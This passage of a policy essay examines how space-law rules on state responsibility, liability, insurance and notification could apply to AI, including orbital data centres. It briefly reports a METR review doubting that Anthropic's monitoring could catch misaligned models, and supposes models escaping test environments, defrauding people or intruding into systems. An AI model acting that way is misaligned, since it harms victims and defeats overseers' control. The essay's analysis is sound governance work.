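| ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab | China | 12 | 2,800 |
| Google and Planet | United States | None | 81 (a reference design) |

Starcloud's satellite carried one Nvidia H100 into orbit in November 2025 and ran a language model the next month, according to EvoDefence's *Orbital compute briefing* (2026). The company also used the satellite to train a tiny model on Shakespeare's works. The Chinese satellites have run Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

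Forecasts for the rest vary widely. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects a pilot fleet at most. Canales used to work at Viasat, which opposed the application, but some of the evidence comes from SpaceX. The company told investors that its goal of launching 100 gigawatts of computing a year would take thousands of launches annually, and Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared. Forethought is more optimistic and thinks orbital data centres could match those on the ground on cost within three to five years if launch prices fall from about $1,500 a kilogram to about $100, though it expects orbit to hold little of the world's AI computing before 2030.

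Forethought also expects slow links between satellites to limit orbital data centres at first to running models. Frontier training would then stay in the large, visible data centres on the ground that a training licence could cover.

### What space law covers on Starmind

Space law covers the satellites thoroughly. The United States must authorize and supervise them and enter each one in its registry. The FCC has specified their radio frequencies and their altitudes, between 500 and 1,002 kilometres. SpaceX must report twice a year how many satellites it has deployed, how many communicated with Earth and how many it has taken out of service, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026).

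Debris is the main unsettled point. Canales reports that the FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 kilometres. The lowest satellites in the layout SpaceX gave the FCC in March are at 686 kilometres, so the company presumably needs further approval for nearly all the fleet.

Christensen and Shi warn that officials wrote the usual safety standards for single satellites. If SpaceX disposed of 99% of a million satellites successfully, 10,000 dead ones would remain in orbit. If each satellite carried a 1-in-1,000 risk of a collision, the fleet would have 1,000 collisions on average. SpaceX may do much better, since it says only one of its satellites now in orbit is inactive.

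The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes the orbits, laser links, frequencies and requested waivers without mentioning AI. The UN register records a satellite's general function, which could be "data processing" for every satellite in the fleet. A foreign government could look up where a satellite was, but not who was using it or whether it was running Grok, a Chinese open-weight model or a weather forecast.

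Registration also does not track model weights. SpaceX could put the same model on thousands of satellites, or replace it with a new one between two half-yearly reports, without changing an orbit or a frequency. When a satellite burns up, the other copies of its model still exist.

The radio licence also gives the government less control than it had over Swarm. Starmind would send its data by laser to Starlink satellites, which would pass it to the ground by radio. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) describes Starmind's own radios as a limited backup. Christensen and Shi note that the FCC and the ITU coordinate radio spectrum, so their procedures don't fully cover systems that rely on lasers. To cut off a customer, officials would have to use their authority over Starlink or over SpaceX as a company.

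SpaceX also argued that the main American law on environmental reviews does not cover operations that occur only in space, because they are outside the country. According to Smith, the FCC ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. A company could similarly argue that an AI law covering only training or deployment "in the United States" does not apply to its data centres in orbit. Congress can prevent this by stating that the law applies in orbit, as it did in 1990 when it extended patent law to inventions used aboard American space objects.

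### Whether running a model is a "national activity in outer space"

Even Capurso, who reads Article VI narrowly, accepts that operating a private satellite is a national activity. It is less clear whether providing an AI service from that satellite is also a national activity.

Cheng's reading depends on whether a state has legal authority to control an activity. It favours including the computation, because the United States keeps jurisdiction over each satellite on its registry, and the chips are part of the satellite. Schmeichel, who like Cheng was not writing about AI, thought a private company's conduct became the nation's only under the ordinary rules of attribution, so his reading favours excluding the computation.

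Another objection, which doesn't depend on Schmeichel, is that the customer asks a question and receives the answer on Earth, and the satellite is only where the chips are. Nobody thinks a telephone conversation becomes a space activity when a satellite carries it. The best reply is probably to separate the operator's activity from the customer's. SpaceX acts in space when it runs Grok on a satellite, but a customer in Lagos uses the answer on Earth.

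National Law Review's *When Satellites Think for Themselves* (2026), by practising lawyers, is more sceptical about jurisdiction in orbit. It describes a hypothetical satellite that processes Europeans' personal data while China and Russia assert that their laws apply as it passes overhead. Their claims would be weak, because states have long accepted that satellites may cross above them without permission. European privacy law could still apply, because its reach can depend on whose data a company handles.

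It is harder to decide which state should supervise a model when its developer rents the computers. If a French developer ran its model on Starmind satellites, the United States would have jurisdiction over the hardware and France over the developer, so each could say the other was the "appropriate" state to supervise the model. Cheng's approach would probably favour the United States as the state of registry, but the treaty doesn't settle the question. Forethought warns that AI developers could exploit such ambiguities.

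### Whether the software developer's state must answer

In *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*, Wedenig and Nelson (2024) argue that Article VI can apply to the state where a software developer is based, even if another country's company operates the satellite. Their main concern is AI that steers spacecraft, for example to avoid collisions. They think the treaty's wording is open enough for developing such software to count as a national activity in space. They add that the developer's state is generally best placed to supervise the work, and that states may not realize they could be responsible for it.

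If they are right, existing law already makes states answerable for some AI developers that have never owned a satellite. But they acknowledge that the scope of Article VI is "a matter of debate", and national laws suggest a narrower view. The Dutch space law, for instance, requires a licence to launch, fly or guide a space object. A developer might therefore need a licence if it guided a satellite itself, but would not need one if it only supplied the operator with software.

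In *Autonomizing Outer Space*, Li (2025) treats the developer's position as a gap in liability law. Li proposes widening the definition of "launching State" to cover more of those involved, which would be unnecessary if it already covered them. This does not directly contradict Wedenig and Nelson, because a state can be responsible under Article VI without being a launching State.

The argument about supervision is strongest when a developer builds and maintains software for a particular satellite, and weaker when a developer releases open weights. Suppose an Indian company downloaded Alibaba's Qwen3 and let it steer a satellite, which then hit a Japanese one. China could have supervised how Alibaba trained the model, but would have had no way to know that someone in India would give it control of a spacecraft. India licensed the satellite and could have asked how the company planned to steer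 it, so India is the better state to hold responsible.

### Whether lost data and harmful outputs count as damage

An AI system's independence does not by itself create a problem for the Liability Convention. Li quotes Bratu, Lodder and van der Linden, who wrote in 2021 that a launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the ground whether or not its satellite acts autonomously. Li accepts that a state could be liable on this basis, but finds it unfair that it might have to pay for decisions by foreign software merely because it provided the launch site. Bratu and her colleagues are right about the present law, and the unfairness is not specific to AI, since India would be just as liable if it launched a foreign satellite with a faulty engine.

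The type of harm matters more, because the Liability Convention covers only harm to people and property. Suppose a fault on an orbital data centre deletes a Kenyan hospital's records. If the only harm is that staff must re-enter them, Kenya would have to argue that the records were property. National Law Review's view that the space treaties "were built for physical harms" counts against that argument. Kenya's best precedent would be Canada's argument that Cosmos 954 had damaged land by making it unfit for use. But the settlement left that argument undecided, and the case involved radioactive debris, which is physical.

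Suppose a model running on a satellite writes and carries out a cyberattack that destroys a Kenyan generator. The generator is plainly property, so the dispute would be about whether a "space object" caused the damage. Space lawyers have long argued about a similar case, in which an aircraft crashes because a navigation satellite sent a wrong signal. On a broad reading, any adequate causal link is enough, and the convention expressly counts a satellite's component parts as part of the space object, which would cover its AI chips. A narrow reading requires the object to hit or contaminate something.

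The narrow reading makes more sense for AI. Otherwise the United States would be absolutely liable for an attack computed 700 kilometres up, but would owe only due diligence for the same attack computed in Tennessee. States accepted absolute liability because of the dangers of spaceflight, and moving a chip into orbit doesn't make the text it produces more dangerous. And if a developer divided its customers' requests between ground and orbit, a victim's right to compensation would depend on which computer had been free at the time.

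### Whether orbit could strengthen control

Governments could arguably control AI better if it ran in orbit. SpaceX trains models and builds, launches and operates satellites, all under American law. The United States could refuse to license a launch unless the company agreed to run only approved models, keep logs and shut the computers down on request. Other countries would also know which government to complain to. A proposal in National Law Review comes closest to this. It would require operators to register their AI systems' capabilities, sources of training data and purposes with an international body before launch. Forethought adds that data held in orbit may be harder to steal.

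American space licences already regulate more than orbits and frequencies. The Federal Aviation Administration can block a payload on grounds of national security or foreign policy, and a remote-sensing licence can restrict which images a company takes or sells. But foreign competition weakens such restrictions. A 1996 law barred American companies from selling satellite images of Israel more detailed than those available from other countries' companies. In 2020 officials relaxed the limit from two metres to 40 centimetres because foreign companies were selling sharper images. As foreign models improved, a limit on what American models may do in orbit would come under the same pressure.

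No American agency has a clear mandate to set conditions on AI use in space. Christensen and Shi report that the government classes orbital data centres as "novel space activities", for which the Commerce Department has proposed only voluntary certification. Voluntary certification fits poorly with Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires authorization and continuing supervision. As of May 2026, when they wrote, the House of Representatives had not advanced a bill to make such oversight compulsory.

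A register compiled before launch would also go out of date, because satellite operators routinely send up new software. National Law Review says orbital AI systems are hard to update, but this is truer of the chips than of the models. A useful licence would need continuing conditions and a way to check compliance. Inspectors can't visit a satellite, so National Law Review suggests remote attestation, in which a computer sends cryptographic evidence of the software it is running. The same technique could be used at a data centre in Tennessee, where inspectors could also examine the machines in person.

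For now, a developer that disliked the conditions could keep its models on the ground. That would change if orbit became the cheapest place to expand. Forethought thinks space could take much or even most of the growth in AI computing during the 2030s, and that SpaceX's Starship is the only rocket likely to make this possible soon. The United States would then have great power over AI through launch licences. So would SpaceX, because it could decide whether to launch its rivals' computers. American officials would have to supervise a company they also rely on to carry their astronauts.

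## Which space-law rules could be written into an agreement on AI

Almost all frontier AI still runs on the ground, so governments would need to agree on new rules to apply something like Article VI to it. Several authors have proposed parts of such an agreement, mostly without space law in mind. Any of these rules would have to work even though people can copy a model, strangers can misuse it, and victims may not notice the harm.

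### A home state that answers for its developers

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues from environmental and human rights law that states may already have a duty to regulate the worst AI risks. Under the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety have since extended the principle to public health. The paper argues that it now also covers AI, which some experts think could cause human extinction.

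Under human rights law, the right to life obliges a state to protect people from private companies as well as from its own officials. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, lists "continuous supervision" among the protective measures, almost the same phrase as in Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. In cases about a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes, the European Court of Human Rights has required states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. The danger need not be imminent, since the committee has considered threats from sea-level rise ten to fifteen years ahead. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has also said that a state can be responsible for significant damage abroad from activities on its territory.

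If all this is right, the United States and China already owe other countries something close to authorization and supervision. But a World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a general principle of law, and some scholars still confine it to the environment. The human rights argument is weakest against the two states that matter most. China signed the civil and political rights treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States has ratified it but holds that it protects only people on American territory, and neither regional court has jurisdiction over the United States. The argument also concerns threats to life, so it would not have helped Australia complain about the Medicare portal.

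An express treaty rule could cover ordinary harm too, and it could settle points that Article VI has left open for almost sixty years. Its drafters could list the activities for which a state is responsible, such as training a model, using it inside the company, running it for customers and publishing its weights. They could also specify which state is responsible for each activity. The developer's home state is the natural choice for training and publication, because it can forbid both. When another company hosts the model, the state with authority over the servers is better placed to act. The drafters could also state whether a state is responsible for a company's breach even if it supervised the company carefully, a question that under Article VI depends on a disputed reading of the word "and".

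States with leading AI developers have good reasons to refuse a liability rule like the one in space law. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar burdens, since both launched satellites and debris from either could land on the other. An AI rule would be lopsided because the United States would be liable for most of the leading developers, and many of the claimants would be countries that have none.

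The United States has also opposed international control of AI in principle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) argues that major new international institutions usually require a crisis, as the United Nations required the Second World War. It also points to the 2024 Global Digital Compact, in which UN members committed to keeping their digital laws consistent with human rights but only called on technology companies to respect those rights. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, by contrast, makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space.

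The United States would still gain a claim against China for harm from Chinese models, which many American companies use, and a way to make amends for an accident without admitting to an attack. A cap on payments would make the rule easier to accept, although the Liability Convention has none.

### Certifying whole countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would rely on trade instead of claims for compensation. They propose an International AI Organization that would inspect countries, as existing bodies do for civil aviation and money laundering. In its strongest form, the system would work like this:

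1. States agree on minimum standards for AI developers and data centres.
2. Each state puts the standards into its own law and has its own regulator enforce them.
3. The organization checks whether the law is adequate and the regulator capable, then certifies the country or refuses.
4. Certified countries ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to them.
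5. A country that does not apply these bans loses its own certificate.

The threat of losing a certificate is meant to solve a common problem with treaties, which is that some government normally has to find the political will to punish a country that breaks the rules. Under this system, the punishment would follow unless governments made an effort to prevent it.

Data centres would play the role in an AI agreement that launch sites play in space law. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a licence for anyone who operates more than about 1,000 data-centre chips. The operator would have to account for its chips, report customers who train frontier models, and refuse computing power to unlicensed developers and projects. Nobody checked for a licence when an American broker booked Swarm's satellites onto an Indian rocket. Under this system, a data-centre operator in India would have to check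 an American customer's licence, and India would risk losing its certificate if operators there routinely failed to do so.

Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, developers would need one licence for the company and another for each large model. Their example threshold for a large model is 10^24 operations, which 1,000 H100 chips could perform in about a month. That would have covered DeepSeek's R1, but by now it would cover many other models too. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the figure as methods improved.

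Certification suits AI better than a registry does, because inspectors would examine institutions instead of trying to count copies of a file. Foreign inspectors also would not need to see developers' trade secrets, because national regulators would deal with the developers. Small countries could ask the organization to inspect companies for them.

The method has worked in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates other countries' aviation regulators, and in May 2021 it downgraded Mexico's. Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until the rating recovered in September 2023, after Mexico had changed its aviation law. AI would be harder to control because model weights can be downloaded from abroad, while aircraft have to land at an airport. A customs officer inspecting imported washing machines also cannot tell which model wrote their software. Trager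 and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than goods. Large companies would probably obey the import ban because they are audited and could lose access to markets, but the ban would not stop a criminal from downloading an open-weight model published in an uncertified country.

The trade threat is also weaker against China or the United States than against a small economy, which certified countries could cut off at little cost to themselves. Trager and colleagues warn that if one key state left, others might follow and the system could break down. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that export controls encourage the excluded country to build its own chip industry, and that the controls stop working once it does.

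Under present law the United States would probably fail its first inspection, because no American authority can refuse to license a training run. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start the system and let others join. A group without the United States would lack the country with most of the world's AI computing power, but it could still set conditions on access to its markets, much as the European Union does now.

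### Strict liability and the money to pay for it

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill for American states. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published it in July 2026. The bill treats frontier AI as courts treat storing explosives, so that the developer pays for a catastrophe however careful it was. A catastrophe means one of the following, with the figures for deaths, injuries and property counted either in one event or over twelve months:

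- at least 100 deaths;
- serious injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of damage to property.

All frontier developers that contributed to the model would be jointly and severally liable. Companies that merely host or use it would be exempt, and a developer could not shift its liability to them by contract. A developer that published its weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes during the next five years, including those caused by modified versions. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), American courts usually stop applying strict liability to a dangerous object once it has left the maker's control, so this clause would change the law considerably.

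Like the Liability Convention, the bill would impose liability regardless of fault, but victims would sue the company themselves instead of waiting for their government to claim from another government. Foreign victims could also sue if the model was available in the state that passed the law. The high thresholds would exclude most incidents. Neither the Medicare intrusion nor the 2025 espionage campaign came close to meeting them.

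The bill counts the developer of an original model among the contributors to any model distilled from it. Suppose a Chinese company used false accounts to train a model on Claude's answers, and that model caused a disaster. A victim could argue that Anthropic had to pay, even though the distillation was against its wishes. Anthropic could reply that its contribution was too remote, a defence the bill allows. The Chinese company might escape liability, because the bill covers only developers that have used more than 10^26 operations in a training run.

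A harder problem is that a company can pay only what it has. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that liability therefore gives it no financial reason to prevent larger losses. The institute's own summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), says a single failure could do more harm than any insurer could absorb. Yet the bill does not require developers to insure against any of that harm.

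American launch law handles this problem by dividing losses into layers. Congress created this system in 1988, partly because of the country's treaty obligations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). The FAA first estimates the "maximum probable loss", the largest loss it can reasonably expect from the launch. Under the U.S. Code, the company must show that it can cover outsiders' claims up to this amount, usually by buying insurance. The required coverage is capped at $500 million, or at the most insurance available on the world market at a reasonable price if that is less.

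The government pays the next layer of claims if Congress provides the money, except for losses caused by the company's wilful misconduct. The statute limits this layer to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. Cackley, of the US Government Accountability Office, told Congress that inflation had raised the limit to about $3 billion by 2013. The company is again responsible for claims above the limit.

Suppose a rocket goes off course and hits a refinery, and the FAA had required $99 million of insurance for the launch. That was the average at the time, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Commercial Space Launch Indemnification Outdated* (2012). With the government's layer at its 2013 size, the losses would divide as follows.

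| Successful claims | Insurer pays | Government pays | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $60 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $99 million | $901 million | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $99 million | $3 billion | $1.901 billion |

If the refinery were in Mexico, the Mexican government could claim the whole $5 billion from the United States under the Liability Convention, regardless of how the Americans divided the bill among themselves.

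The model bill's threshold for property damage is $1 billion. For damage of that amount, the insurer in this example would pay about a tenth and taxpayers would pay the rest. Even if a launch company had the maximum $500 million of insurance, the government would pay half. Launch companies accept licensing and safety reviews in return for this support. A government that promised to cover AI developers' losses without licensing them would take on the risk without any power to reduce it.

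Governments may also compete to offer generous terms. In 2012 China, France and Russia set no limit on what they would cover, according to Occupational Health & Safety. Congress has kept extending the American arrangement, and SpaceNews reports that a December 2024 defence bill continued it until September 2028. Countries that want to attract AI developers could make similar offers.

### Whether insurers could price AI harm

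The FAA can estimate losses from a launch because it knows the rocket's route, its fuel and roughly how many people are below. Its rules disregard losses to outsiders that have less than a one-in-ten-million chance of happening. The FAA can also learn from a long record, which the Congressional Research Service puts at about 676 licensed launches and re-entries from 1989 to 2023. As of 2012, no accident had required the government to pay.

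Insurers have no loss record for catastrophic AI harm. Nobody can calculate the chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic, and the next model may be much more capable than the last. Thousands of customers also use the same model with the same flaws, so many of them could suffer losses at once, leaving an insurer with more claims than it could pay.

Smaller harms are easier to price, since insurers already cover the cost of investigating computer intrusions. Insurers are trying to limit their cover for larger harms. Since March 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies.

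Strict liability might make insurers even more cautious. Ball writes that in the 1980s, uncertainty about American liability law left vaccine makers, aircraft makers and even day-care providers unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get any. For vaccines, Congress created a fund that compensates people without a finding of fault, and a small tax on each dose pays for it. Ball cites estimates that about 85% of the fund's spending on claims reaches victims, compared with about half in ordinary lawsuits. A tax on large-scale computing could pay for a similar fund for AI.

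Nuclear power may be a better model than rockets, because a reactor accident can cost far more than the reactor's operator owns. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the American nuclear industry's liability to the insurance available to it, and suggests that a similar limit could persuade AI developers to accept certification. Under the current version of the act, each operator buys private insurance, and all operators contribute if an accident exceeds that coverage, which makes about $16 billion available. Half a dozen frontier developers in such a pool would have a financial interest in one another's safety. The paper also notes that someone must still bear any damage above the liability limit.

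States could model an AI treaty on the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage of 1963, which requires each member state to hold reactor operators liable regardless of fault and make them carry insurance. If the insurance falls short of an agreed limit, the state must make up the difference. Such a treaty would give foreign victims someone who could pay, without requiring a government to accept a company's conduct as its own.

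### Telling the countries affected

A duty to notify would be easier to adopt, but its drafters could not copy the Rescue Agreement, which puts the duty on the country where debris lands. Under a similar rule, Australia would still have waited 84 days to hear about the Medicare intrusion.

States took the opposite approach after the Chernobyl disaster of 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires the country with the reactor to notify any states the accident may affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The notice must give the time, place and nature of the accident.

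An agreement on AI could require a developer to tell its home state within 72 hours of discovering that its model had entered someone else's systems without permission, or that a customer was using the model in a serious attack. The home state would then have another day to tell the affected government, through an office that is open around the clock. The notice would list what the model had read, copied or changed and which network addresses it had used. The developer would have to keep its logs and correct the notice as it learned more, as OpenAI eventually did about the stolen credentials. States could also agree that a notice was not an admission of fault, which would make prompt reporting less risky.

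This duty to give notice would not require anyone to count copies of a model or decide who was to blame. But it would do little about open-weight models or about intrusions the developer had missed. Governments might also stay silent if a notice would reveal a software flaw that their intelligence agencies wanted to exploit.

### What continuing supervision could confirm

Continuing supervision of satellites is fairly modest and covers simple facts, such as those in SpaceX's half-yearly reports on Starmind. An AI regulator could check similar facts about a developer, such as whether it keeps its weights secure, reviews its agents' logs and can stop a model quickly. Confirming that the model itself is safe is much harder.

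METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, encountered this difficulty in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had argued that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR thought this was probably true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

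A state could not rely on such a finding for long. If a model is safe mainly because of what it cannot do, the assurance ends when a more capable model replaces it. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, and these made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. A foreign government with access only to the public version would have judged the monitoring too favourably.

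A treaty could therefore require a state to supervise how a developer works, but could not reasonably require it to guarantee the model's safety. Ball gives another reason to focus on the company. Developers change their models almost weekly, so an approval for one version soon goes out of date, while the company and its procedures last longer. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty already focuses on the company and leaves individual space objects to the registry.

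A home state can also influence developers without a licence or a treaty. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, said the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks, but it did not announce a pause.

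The American government evidently has close contact with companies it has no power to license. As Chesterman argues more broadly, states control markets and the supply of chips, but a few companies decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards. A formal licence would at least make clear whether a company could refuse a government request.

Other countries had no say in this case, although weaknesses in widely used cryptography would affect them too. A duty to notify affected states would work badly, because telling every government about a weakness comes close to publishing it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

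### Private supervisors

Ball doubts that governments can agree on AI rules while the United States and China are rivals, and argues that private organizations work across borders more easily. Under his proposal, a government would license several private bodies to set safety standards. Developers that chose one and submitted to yearly audits would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

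Shipping gives this idea some support. Private companies called classification societies inspect ships for the states whose flags the ships fly, and a large society may work for more than a hundred states. But shipowners can choose both the flag and the society, so they can look for lenient ones. To address this problem in AI, Ball suggests that the government could withdraw a lax body's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose its legal protection.

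A private auditor can inspect a foreign company only with that company's consent. METR, for example, could not compel a Chinese developer to share unpublished evidence. If the auditor missed something and another country was injured, that country would also have no claim against the auditor's home state.

Ball thinks a company should probably be liable if its model escaped from a testing environment and began defrauding people, so his proposal would leave room for a claim over an accident like the Medicare intrusion. People harmed by a developer's customers would have less recourse. If hackers used a certified American model to wreck a power station in Vietnam, the station's owners could usually not sue the developer in the United States, and the hackers might be impossible to find. Protecting the developer would be easier to defend if the American government took over its liability, as it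 does for part of a rocket company's losses.
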